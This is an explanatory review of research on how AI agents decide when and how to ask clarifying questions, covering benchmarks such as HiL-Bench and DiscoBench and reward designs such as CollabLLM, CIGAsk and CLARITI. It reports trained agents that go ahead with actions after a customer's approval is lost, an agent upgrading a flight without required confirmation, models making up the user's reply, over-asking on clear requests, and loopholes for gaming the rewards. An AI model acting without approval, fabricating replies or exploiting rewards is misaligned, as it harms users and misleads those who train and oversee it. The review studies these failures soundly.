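In a short account of their *HiL-Bench* study, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) conclude that one model family needs to learn to detect uncertainty, another to act on it, and the third to ask precisely. The evidence about Claude is thin. They report that Claude had recognised it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", where a model pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. That is nine runs out of 20, all on database tasks and with no way for Claude to ask. When it could ask, the figure was eight out of 20, compared with 12 out of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 out of 35 for Gemini. Claude was still the only model to say outright that a task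 couldn't be done.

### The ranking in December 2026

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The margins of error are more than four points each way, so the order of these three is uncertain. Fable 5.2 also ran at medium reasoning effort, while some other models ran at their highest setting.

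Scale Labs doesn't label the scores in its ranking. Many of them match a whole number of tasks out of 300, expressed as a percentage, which suggests that they show the share of tasks solved. But Claude Opus 4.6 has a score of 38.33, while according to the text above the ranking, it solved 24% of tasks and no model's Ask-F1 exceeded 44%. The ranked scores should therefore be compared only with each other.

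Scores in the ranking have risen substantially. Anthropic's best score rose from 38.33 with Opus 4.6 to 77.33 with Fable 5.2, Google's from 35.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.00 with Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's from 9.67 with GPT-5.4 to 68.00 with GPT-6.1 Terra. However, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than the models before them. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar tasks, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Scores on the 100 private tasks alone would help show whether it does.

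Agents are still worse at asking questions than at coding. Claude Opus 5 scores 57.00 on HiL-Bench, but on another of its rankings, Scale Labs reports that the model solves 99% of the fully specified tasks in a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks and the software around the model differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

### Letting agents' failures classify the gaps

Human reviewers can misjudge what an agent will manage without. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues had a language model pick out details in complete tasks and estimate how critical and how guessable each one was. They then deleted details and let agents attempt the shortened tasks several times. The results put each of the 285 versions they released into one of three classes:

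- **Outcome-critical** (121 versions): every attempt fails, so a question is necessary.
- **Divergent** (94): some attempts succeed and others don't. A question is useful because the agent no longer has to be lucky.
- **Benign** (70): every attempt succeeds, so the agent can work out the missing detail, and asking about it is over-asking.

They discarded versions in which the deletion created a different task. If a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, an agent that returns all users has done what it was told, even though it fails the original test.

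The classes depend on which agents made the attempts and how many they made. An agent with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly would fail three times in a row about half the time, which would make a divergent version look outcome-critical. A better model may also infer what an earlier one couldn't, so the classes need rechecking as models improve.

Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for agents to handle than deleting it. The vague phrase often led them to confidently assume the wrong thing, whereas a deletion could make it obvious that something was missing.

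LHAW also measures how much each question improves an agent's results. On its tool-use tasks, the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rose by 32 percentage points when they could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs and solved 79% of the tasks whether or not it could ask.

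In a further experiment, the researchers varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about how busy its user was. When told the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, it asked 266 questions across 300 runs, and its average progress through the tasks was 25.6 points higher than when it couldn't ask. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and progress was 16.7 points higher. It asked fewer than half as many questions but kept about two-thirds of the benefit, so the questions it dropped were less valuable on average. This is some evidence that a model can rank its own questions by importance, though it also dropped some that mattered.

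### Calculating what an answer is worth

Trial runs show whether a gap causes failure, but only roughly how much it matters. The Ask2Decide test in *From Questions to Decisions* calculates this. It has 43 planning problems, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. A simulated service operator has facts that are missing from the records, and the agent has to ask for them before it submits a plan.

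Each plan has a loss between 0 and 1. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1. Write ℓ(x; θ) for the loss of plan x in situation θ. For a hidden fact h, let θ₀ be the situation without it and θ₁ the situation with it. The value of knowing h is

Δ = minₓ max{ℓ(x; θ₀), ℓ(x; θ₁)}.

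An agent that hasn't asked must choose one plan for both situations. The solver finds the plan whose worse result is least bad, and Δ is that plan's loss in the worse situation. If Δ is zero, one plan is best in both situations, so asking can't improve the result.

A fact can greatly affect profit without being worth asking about, if it doesn't change the best decision. In one task, which involves blending sweets, the best achievable profit is $2,800. It would have been $3,250 if the price of glucose syrup had stayed as recorded, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the agent loses nothing by not asking. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it has a Δ of 0.093.

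The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, the fact that one vehicle has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40 has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has a Δ of zero for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. A fixed list of "important questions" would therefore be wrong for at least some agents.

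Δ considers only the worse case, whereas the value of information that Dong and colleagues use averages over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. Δ therefore needs no probabilities, but it gives a very unlikely road closure the same weight as a likely one.

To test whether agents can tell which facts matter, the researchers added "twins", which resemble the facts that matter but leave the best plan unchanged. For example, one fact that matters is that a vehicle must return by 10:00. Its twin is that a second vehicle must return by 10:40. The table shows what four models learned before they submitted their first plan.

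| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Loss with all facts given | Loss when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.98 |

Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which planned almost perfectly when it had every fact, submitted an unworkable first plan on 58% of tasks. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the relevant facts only slightly more often than their irrelevant twins. This difference vanished on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

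Asking is harder in this test than it often is in real life. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "any other constraints?" gets no answer. A real dispatcher might well mention the driver who has to leave early. The rule lets the researchers see which facts the agent asked about, but it probably makes the losses in the last column higher than they would be with a helpful colleague.

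### Searching when they should ask

An agent with a search engine can search instead of asking, and may keep searching for something that only the user knows. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) introduces DiscoBench to study this problem. It has 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several steps to answer. The researchers made 463 of the steps ambiguous, for instance by using a description that fits several films or by getting a fact wrong. A simulated user has a clue that identifies what was meant.

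Ambiguity caused much of the difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% when the researchers removed the ambiguities. Models noticed factual errors more easily than descriptions with several matches. An error tends to conflict with the search results, but an agent given a vague description can follow the first plausible match.

The researchers compared how agents handled 146 ambiguous steps with whether they got each step right. Averaged over nine models, agents succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed directly, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Tao and colleagues argue that repeated searching is often a sign that the agent has already found several candidates but hasn't asked which one is right.

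The benefit of asking is real, but the test design accounts for part of it, because the simulated user always has the clue the model needs. The gap between the two kinds of guessing is less certain, because the models chose when to keep searching and may have done so on the harder steps. This would lower their success rate even if the searching itself did no harm.

DiscoBench also separates knowing when to ask from asking well. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of its questions got it past the step where it was stuck. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, but only 60.7% of its questions had that effect. Telling Qwen3.6-Max to ask more would probably help it, while MiniMax-M2.7 needs to ask better questions.

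### Simulated users don't get tired

These tests don't show how many questions a person would put up with, because their simulated users answer at once and never lose patience. LHAW described the user as a busy executive in the agent's instructions, but the simulated user still replied as readily as before. Tests can penalise needless questions, as Ask-F1 does, but researchers choose the size of the penalty.

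Real people also give worse answers than simulated ones. In *From Questions to Decisions*, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, they left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left out that fact in 7% of replies. The researchers used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left it out in 48%.

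The difference can raise or lower scores. With one model as the agent, 48.5% of first plans were unworkable with the ordinary simulated operator and 32.9% with people. After corrections, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%. In every version, an agent did far better with complete information, so the main finding doesn't depend on the simulation. A gap of a few points between two models might depend on it.

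HiL-Bench's simulated user recognised 91% of valid questions in a check against human judgments. At that rate, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four gaps would get all four answers the first time in only about 69% of runs. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but that would lower its precision. The simulated user's mistakes may therefore be part of why the leading models fall short of a perfect score. The simulated user also answers only one gap per question, although a real user might prefer a single message covering all four.

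Instructions also affect the results. According to Scale Labs, the HiL-Bench prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and to ask when they can't resolve something from their materials. The ranking therefore measures how well models ask when told to, and many users never give that instruction. In DiscoBench, a reminder that requests might be ambiguous raised the average share of correct answers across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7, however, asked nearly twice as many questions and its score fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

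Scale Labs has since rerun HiL-Bench with commercial coding agents, using their default prompts and, where they had one, their own tool for asking questions. The agents were still poor at asking questions. Specially tuned instructions raised the share of tasks that OpenAI's Codex solved from 7% to 53%, but raised Claude Code's share only from 3% to 15%. A developer who picks a model for its place in the ranking would still need to test it inside the product, with the instructions that users will have.

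## Training with rewards that look ahead in the conversation

A clarifying question often looks worse than an answer at the time it is asked, so preference training that rates one message at a time may discourage questions. Several research groups have tried to solve this by continuing the conversation before scoring the question. During training, a simulated user replies, the model uses the reply, and the question gets a higher score if the result is better.

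### Keeping the questions that led to better answers

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained Mistral 7B to ask about people's preferences before responding to everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a request and a description of an invented user, and writes an ideal answer for that person.
2. Mistral, which can't see the description, holds ten conversations with a simulated user who can. It asks up to three questions in each.
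3. The researchers calculate how likely each conversation makes the ideal answer. If t is the request, s the conversation and g the ideal answer, the score is log p(g | t, s), with the probability taken from the original Mistral.
4. They keep the best of the ten conversations and train the original model on its questions. The new model then holds the next round of conversations.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Better questions may explain only part of this. When the original model answered using the trained model's conversations, GPT-4 preferred those answers to its usual ones just 57% of the time, and 50% after a third round. Andukuri and colleagues think the original model hadn't learned to use the replies to the questions.

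Training on the questions alone made the model worse, because it forgot how to answer and kept asking. STaR-GATE prevented this by also training the model on its own answers. But it doesn't teach a model when to ask, because the researchers set the length of each conversation and the score doesn't penalize questions.

### Judging the answer that follows the reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed "double-turn" preferences, in which each rater replies to the model's clarifying question, reads the answer that follows, and judges whether it is the one they wanted. The method favours whichever first message, a question or a direct answer, satisfied the most raters. If five raters disagreed about which sport "football" meant, a good question would therefore beat a direct answer. If all five meant the same sport, the two would tie, and the direct answer would win because it saves the user a turn.

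The experiments used simulated raters, each of which expected an answer that a human annotator had given to a real Google query. The researchers also tried scoring questions by how likely they made the expected answers, much as STaR-GATE does. Scoring them by whether the final answer was right worked better for all three models they trained, by 0.6 to 5.6 points out of 100.

The models learned what to ask better than they learned when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3. It would have scored 23.4 by asking equally often at random, and a version that always asked scored 32.8.

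Always asking helped even with queries that had only one meaning. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. The simulated user had access to the expected answer, so its replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers discarded any that stated the answer outright. Real users usually don't know the answer, so they couldn't give such hints.

### Contrasting asking with answering

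Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, developed action-based contrastive self-training, which teaches a model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. The method starts from conversations labelled with the right action at each point. Gemini writes a message that takes the wrong action, such as a guess where the model should have asked, and the model learns to prefer the right one.

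The model also writes its own message at each point. If it asks when it should answer, or the reverse, that message becomes an example to avoid. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes an example to imitate if the answer is good enough, and one to avoid if it isn't.

In one test, a user asked for a company's total liabilities when the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model trained only to imitate good conversations gave the 2019 figure. The model trained with the new method asked which year the user meant and then gave the correct figure for 2018.

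With 50 training conversations about financial reports, the new method scored 57.2 out of 100 on answers that followed a clarifying question, compared with 43.5 for imitation. Without the simulated continuations, it scored 50.1. The continuations hardly affected the choice between asking and answering, which scored 82.2 with them and 81.4 without. Looking ahead mainly helped the model use the replies to its questions, and it learned when to ask from the labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels could teach a model to ask unnecessary questions.

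### How CollabLLM scores a message

CollabLLM, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, looks further ahead and can score any message, whether or not it is a question. Let h be the conversation so far, m the model's next message, g the user's goal, and f a possible continuation. The value of the message is the average reward over the conversations that might follow:

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, f | g)].

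The reward for a conversation has three terms:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement.

- Task success compares the final product with a reference, for example by running tests on a program.
- The second term stands for the user's effort. It counts the tokens, or pieces of words, that the user has to read and write, and can deduct at most 1. For programming and mathematics λ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens deduct 0.5. For documents, which are longer, it is 0.0001.
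- Engagement is a rating from 0 to 1 by another language model.

Nobody can average over every possible continuation, so the researchers simulate three for each message, each up to two exchanges long. Scoring one message can take six replies from the simulated user and six from the model, plus the judge's ratings. They chose two exchanges as a good balance between better results and extra computation.

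### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, a case adapted from one in the CollabLLM study. The model can write the program immediately, assuming the user wants common words such as "the" removed, or it can ask whether to keep them. A judge who sees only the model's reply gives the program 0.8 for helpfulness and the question 0.4.

Now suppose the researchers simulate three continuations of each message, with the invented scores below.

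| Simulated conversation | Task success | Deduction for effort | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program first, and the guess was right | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Program first, and the user gets it corrected | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Program first, and it is still wrong at the end | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Question first (the same in all three) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Writing the program first scores 0.67 on average and asking first scores 1.5, so asking first is better. In the real case, too, the helpfulness rating was higher for the immediate program and the conversation reward was higher for the question.

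The engagement term can also reward a needless question. If every user wanted the common words removed, writing the program first would score 1.2, but asking first would score 1.5. Without the engagement term, writing first would score 0.8 and asking first 0.7, so the model would correctly learn not to ask.

CollabLLM learned to over-ask to some extent. Wu and colleagues took a version trained on programming tasks and tested it on questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also failed to directly answer 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

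### Results with simulated and real users

In simulated conversations, Wu and colleagues compared CollabLLM with the same Llama model prompted to be proactive and ask questions. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but the starting scores were low. One of the best versions solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and its programs passed 13% of the time, compared with 11%. It also wrote less text per conversation on all three kinds of task. Its engagement scores improved much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on documents, but the training had rewarded engagement directly.

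The researchers then had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the proactive version or CollabLLM. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. They also spent 15.6% less time than those who used the proactive version. Some users said the proactive version kept asking the same questions, and one person complained that CollabLLM also asked for information they had already given.

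The study's rules favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges and were instructed to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. Someone in a hurry might have pasted in everything, leaving the assistant less to ask about.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, let people stop answering whenever they liked. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask about images that users wanted to create. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details in each, and rewarded the model for the share of those details that appeared in its final description. Training raised this share from 28% to 78% with a patient simulated user. It made no real difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the gain came from the conversation,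 not better guessing.

In their study, 76 people tried to recreate photographs with help from the model before and after its training. The trained model produced images closer to the originals, and people answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9. The questions and answers were longer, so people read and wrote more overall even though they answered fewer questions. The average conversation grew from 195 words to 267, but people still finished sooner, in 440 seconds instead of 534.

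This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions, but not that it knows when to ask, because both versions asked something at every turn until the person stopped them. In simulation, when the trained models could decide for themselves when to stop asking, they stopped too soon. The share of hidden details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when they had to ask one question per detail.

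### Problems with simulated users

M R and colleagues also tested whether a less patient simulated user would make training more realistic. They trained a second version of the model with users who could stop answering at any point. When they tested both versions on impatient users, this second version recovered 66% of the hidden details, and the version trained with patient users recovered 69%.

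The way impatience was simulated may explain this result. The simulated user stopped at random, regardless of how useful the questions were. Real people answered fewer questions from the better assistant. M R and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough, and suggest that future simulated users should stop for the same reason.

Some simulated users are also unusually forthcoming. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains agents on airline and shop tasks with a simulated user whose instructions label vagueness and changes of mind as "rare". Wu and colleagues told their simulated user to start with vague requests, make as little effort as possible and occasionally get things wrong. This is probably closer to how people behave, although a single model is still imitating a careless user.

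A model may also learn habits that suit only the simulated user it trained with. In the STaR-GATE experiments, the trained model's win rate peaked at 72% with the simulated user from training, but at 65% and 62% when other models played the user. Those models were smaller, so they may have simulated the user less well. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the simulated user before the agent. The agent then practises with this user, whose private thoughts and reactions provide feedback on the agent's individual messages.

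### Whether agents that act keep the gains

Writing documents and describing images involve no irreversible actions. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use tools to serve simulated customers. The agents handled online shop orders in one test, τ²-bench, and made travel and restaurant bookings in another, ToolWOZ. The agents' reward depended on how the task turned out, and every message in a conversation got the same credit.

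The researchers trained the agents with customers who stated everything clearly, then tested them with customers whose sentences each had a 40% chance of being replaced by "[inaudible]". The table shows the percentage of tasks that two sizes of Qwen3.5 completed, first with full replies and then with incomplete ones.

| Agent and task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, shop | 46.7 → 32.0 | 53.9 → 41.2 |
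| Larger model, bookings | 77.3 → 69.0 | 85.5 → 74.6 |
| Smaller model, shop | 41.2 → 30.7 | 40.2 → 33.3 |
| Smaller model, bookings | 49.0 → 40.7 | 74.9 → 63.7 |

Training helped in three of the four cases, and those agents kept most of their advantage when replies were incomplete. The trained agents lost 7 to 13 points because of the missing sentences, while the untrained ones lost 8 to 15. Training with forthcoming customers therefore doesn't seem to have made the agents more sensitive to missing information, but it didn't teach them to cope with it either.

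Training with incomplete replies didn't reliably help either. Even when every reply arrived whole, the larger shop agent trained on incomplete replies drew 28.7 sentences from each customer, compared with 19.1 for the one trained on complete replies, and it completed no more tasks. When instructed to have customers repeat themselves, the booking agents asked five times as often after a gap, but this had almost no effect on success.

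A single request at the right moment raised the reward more than a request after every gap. Bao and colleagues continued 150 booking conversations in several ways from a point where a needed detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the customer's original words raised the reward by 11 points. Asking the customer once to repeat the detail recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every gap recovered 12%. The researchers later found that they had mislabelled 45 of the conversations. In the other 105, asking once recovered 25%.

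The STAGPO training method improved results by changing how the agent receives credit. The agent keeps a private note of what the task requires and what the customer has already said. When several attempts at a task reach the same situation according to these notes, a message earns extra credit if its attempt turned out better than the others. With incomplete replies in both training and testing, the larger model completed 81.5% of bookings, compared with 74.8% when every message shared the same credit. The smaller model completed 76.8%, compared with 72.0%. On the shop tasks, the larger model scored one point higher with STAGPO than with the next-best method, which is within the margin of error.

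STAGPO also worked when the agent trained only with forthcoming customers. The larger model then completed 80.8% of bookings in which customers gave incomplete replies, almost as many as when it had trained on such replies. For this model, giving credit to the right messages mattered more than making the simulated customer less forthcoming.

The ordinary training had a more serious side effect on confirmation requests. The shop's reward depends only on whether the final database is correct, so an agent gets no reward for getting approval first. Before training, when the customer's "yes" was inaudible, the larger model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18%. After training with forthcoming customers, it went ahead 78% of the time. Going ahead would usually have been harmless in training because the customer had said yes, but a real customer whose reply is lost may have said no. To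 prevent this, the reward would have to penalise actions the customer hasn't approved, even when they produce the right database.

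## Training with a reward for each question

A reward for the finished task doesn't show which questions helped. Suppose a database task leaves out four details, and an agent needs all of them to get the right result. In one attempt it asks about three and guesses the fourth wrong, and in another it asks nothing. Both attempts fail and receive zero reward, although the first came much closer. In a third attempt the agent succeeds after asking four useful questions and six pointless ones, and all ten questions get equal credit.

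Many researchers in this area use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a close variant. The model attempts the same task several times, and the credit for attempt i depends on how its reward rᵢ compares with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

If all the attempts fail, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that task. This will often happen with an agent that misses most gaps at first. Researchers have therefore begun to score the questions themselves.

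### A reward for each gap found

The tasks in HiL-Bench come with a list of planted gaps, so Trinh and colleagues could check each question against the list. They judged Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined score for relevance and coverage, too sparse a signal to train on directly. They replaced it with a sum:

R = 0.3 × (questions that hit a gap) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (gaps found ÷ gaps in the task).

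If a task has four gaps and the agent finds three of them with five questions, it earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. If it asks nothing, it earns zero. Finding another gap in such a task adds 0.55 and a wasted question subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding one is above about 15%. Many people would lose patience with an assistant if close to 85% of its questions were wasted, so the penalty may be too low for real use.

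Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 database tasks and, in a separate run, on 120 programming tasks. They tested each version on 30 new tasks of each kind. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. The model also solved more tasks, although it was not rewarded for solving them. This is good evidence that poor questions had limited its performance.

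The model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. A simpler possible explanation is that it learned to ask more often and more narrowly. Both kinds of task used the same simulated user, which rejects broad questions and fills one gap at a time, so asking this way would help in both even if the model got no better at detecting uncertainty. Because every task had at least three gaps, the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model refrains from asking when nothing is missing.

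### A reward for what the reply reveals

Few real tasks come with a list of gaps. Li and colleagues instead use the correct answer, which many training sets already include. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the user's reply helps a second model predict that answer. If y* is the correct answer, the score is

IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | same conversation without the reply).

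The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. The fixed copy gives the correct figure a probability of 20% (the probabilities here are invented). The agent asks which year the user means, the user says 2019, and the probability rises to 80%. The score is log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39, which the method multiplies by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.42. If the agent instead asks for "more context" and the user just repeats the request, the probability stays at 20% and the reward is zero. The probabilities before and after the user's reply are both calculated with the agent's question included, so the agent can't earn credit by putting a likely answer into the question.

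This score applies only when the agent asks something, so it can't correct an agent that never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty at the end of the conversation, using labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking about an ambiguous request gets 0.6 more reward than staying silent, while asking about a clear one gets only 0.3 less. Based on these rewards alone, asking has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may weaken this incentive to ask.

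Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions about financial reports, then removed each part of the reward in turn. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the model asked a question, and a score out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones.

| Reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answers after asking | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
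| Complete | 87.3 | 26.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Without the bonus | 17.1 | 3.6 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| Without the reply score | 76.3 | 16.7 | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| Without either | 8.7 | 3.5 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

The bonus mainly affected how often the model asked questions, and the reply score mainly affected how useful those questions were. Without the bonus, the model also more often made up the user's reply or restated the request instead of asking a question.

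The complete version still asked too many questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so in 100 requests the model would ask about roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, making most of its questions unnecessary. The same method worked better on Gemma-2-9B, another small open model, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. A developer therefore can't assume that the same reward will limit unnecessary questions equally well in a different model.

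### A reward for learning the user's goal

An agent that exchanges goods or changes bookings often has no single correct answer to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, published at the ICML 2026 conference, uses a written description of what the user wants. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the conversation after each of the main agent's tool calls and decides whether to ask the user something. If x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the reply, and G the true goal, written in L tokens, the reward is

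R = (1/L) log P(G | x, Q, A) − (1/L) log P(G | x).

Dividing by L stops long goals from producing larger rewards than short ones. In the paper's example, a customer wants to swap a pair of synthetic sneakers for leather ones in a larger size, using a gift card. The agent already knows about the shoes but not the gift card.

| What the agent asks | Before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer still wants the exchange | −3.26 | −3.32 | −0.05 |
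| Which payment method to use | −3.26 | −2.62 | +0.65 |
| Nothing | −3.26 | −3.26 | 0 |

An average of −3.26 means the model gave each token of the goal a probability of about 3.8%. After the customer named the gift card, that probability nearly doubled to 7.3%. The other question only made the customer repeat what the agent already knew, so it scored slightly worse than asking nothing.

That question was also a confirmation request. A customer's "yes" adds nothing to the description of the goal, so this reward discourages asking for approval. In one of the paper's examples, the agent upgraded a flight without the explicit confirmation the airline's policy required, and the small model asked about the budget only afterwards. The reward also counts every part of the goal equally, whether or not it affects what the agent should do.

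The researchers trained the model on shop tasks and tested it with five main agents. With the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task, the agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. With an untrained model more than four times as large, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the rate was 23.0%. Most of the improvement came from airline tasks, which the model hadn't trained on, but there were only 50 of these, so the gain amounts to two or three tasks per agent. One agent solved just 18% of tasks even when the user explained everything at the start, so better questions could do little for it. It solved 17.8% with the trained model's help.

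Training the small model on another model's ratings of question quality worked worse. The same agent then solved 13.2% of tasks, less than the 15.4% it solved with no questions. Success fell to 12.8% when the researchers left out the "before" term. This result is harder to interpret, because the term is the same for every question at a given point in a conversation and the training compares only such questions with each other, so removing it should hardly matter. The difference may come from how the researchers scored silence, or from chance variation between training runs. If it was chance, the method's own gain of 2.4 points for this agent is also uncertain.

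The two information-gain methods differ in which model does the scoring. The ICML paper uses the model being trained, so that the reward reflects what that model has learned from the reply. Li and colleagues tried this with CIGAsk, and the model then asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. They argue that the reward drifts when the model being trained also calculates it. Their result comes from a single training run on a different kind of task, so it doesn't settle which model should do the scoring.

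### CLARITI

Users can't always supply the most valuable information. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this in the reward for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that questions the user before a coding agent starts work. They chose not to reward the final result because the coding agent would have to run for up to 30 steps after every set of questions, and its success or failure wouldn't show what was wrong with the questions.

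They first measured which information matters. Removing details from real software issues cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then calculated Shapley values, which estimate how much each kind of detail contributes on average when combined with the others. Error messages and similar evidence of the fault contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlapped, but they used it to set the weights in the reward.

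The reward is the average of four scores for a whole set of questions:

- **Non-redundancy** is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity** is the share that don't duplicate one another or reuse a template from other issues.
- **Answerability** is the share whose answers appear in the complete version of the issue. A user can share an error log but probably can't describe the software's internal order of execution.
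- **Relevance** is the average weight of the information requested, from 0.34 for errors down to 0.065 for outside references.

A set that fails an early check gets no reward from the later ones, so the model can't score well on answerability by asking about things the issue already states.

On 250 issues with missing details, the coding agent solved 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the complete issue. With CLARITI asking the questions, it solved 36.8%, at 3.0 questions per issue. With GPT-5, which is now an old model, it solved 35.6%, at 5.1 questions per issue. The two are effectively tied on success, since they differ by only three issues, but CLARITI asks fewer questions. CLARITI asked about errors in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI got roughly one useful reply per issue.

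When the researchers trained a version without the answerability score, success dropped to 24.4%. They take this as proof that unanswerable questions do harm, but something else probably contributed to the drop. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano, whose share was also 34%, helped the agent reach 29.6% success.

### Questions that pay off later

Scoring each question by what it reveals immediately can make an agent short-sighted. If a user writes "help me work on this text", the agent has to learn that they want a translation before it can sensibly ask which language they need. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, deal with this by adding two rewards together. One counts the new details in the reply, up to a limit. The other looks ahead, as CollabLLM does, by averaging the value of possible continuations:

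value of a continuation = F₁ − λ × (number of questions),

where F₁ measures how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, and λ is the penalty per question. The researchers map out the possible conversations before training starts, so they don't need to run a simulated user during it.

The researchers removed details from real requests to a commercial assistant. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in about 2% of cases, whether or not anything was missing. Afterwards it asked one for about 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones. Without the look-ahead, the model's questions each gathered almost as many details, but they led to final answers to the vaguest requests that covered less of what the user wanted, scoring 0.60 instead of 0.67.

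### Known answers and loopholes

All of these rewards depend on information that a deployed agent doesn't have, and a model can earn each of them without asking well.

| Method | What training requires | What a model could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench reward | A list of the gaps in each task | Long-shot questions lose little |
| CIGAsk | Correct answers and ambiguity labels | A simulated user might give the answer away |
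| Information gain about the goal | A full description of the user's goal | A helpful simulated user rewards vague questions |
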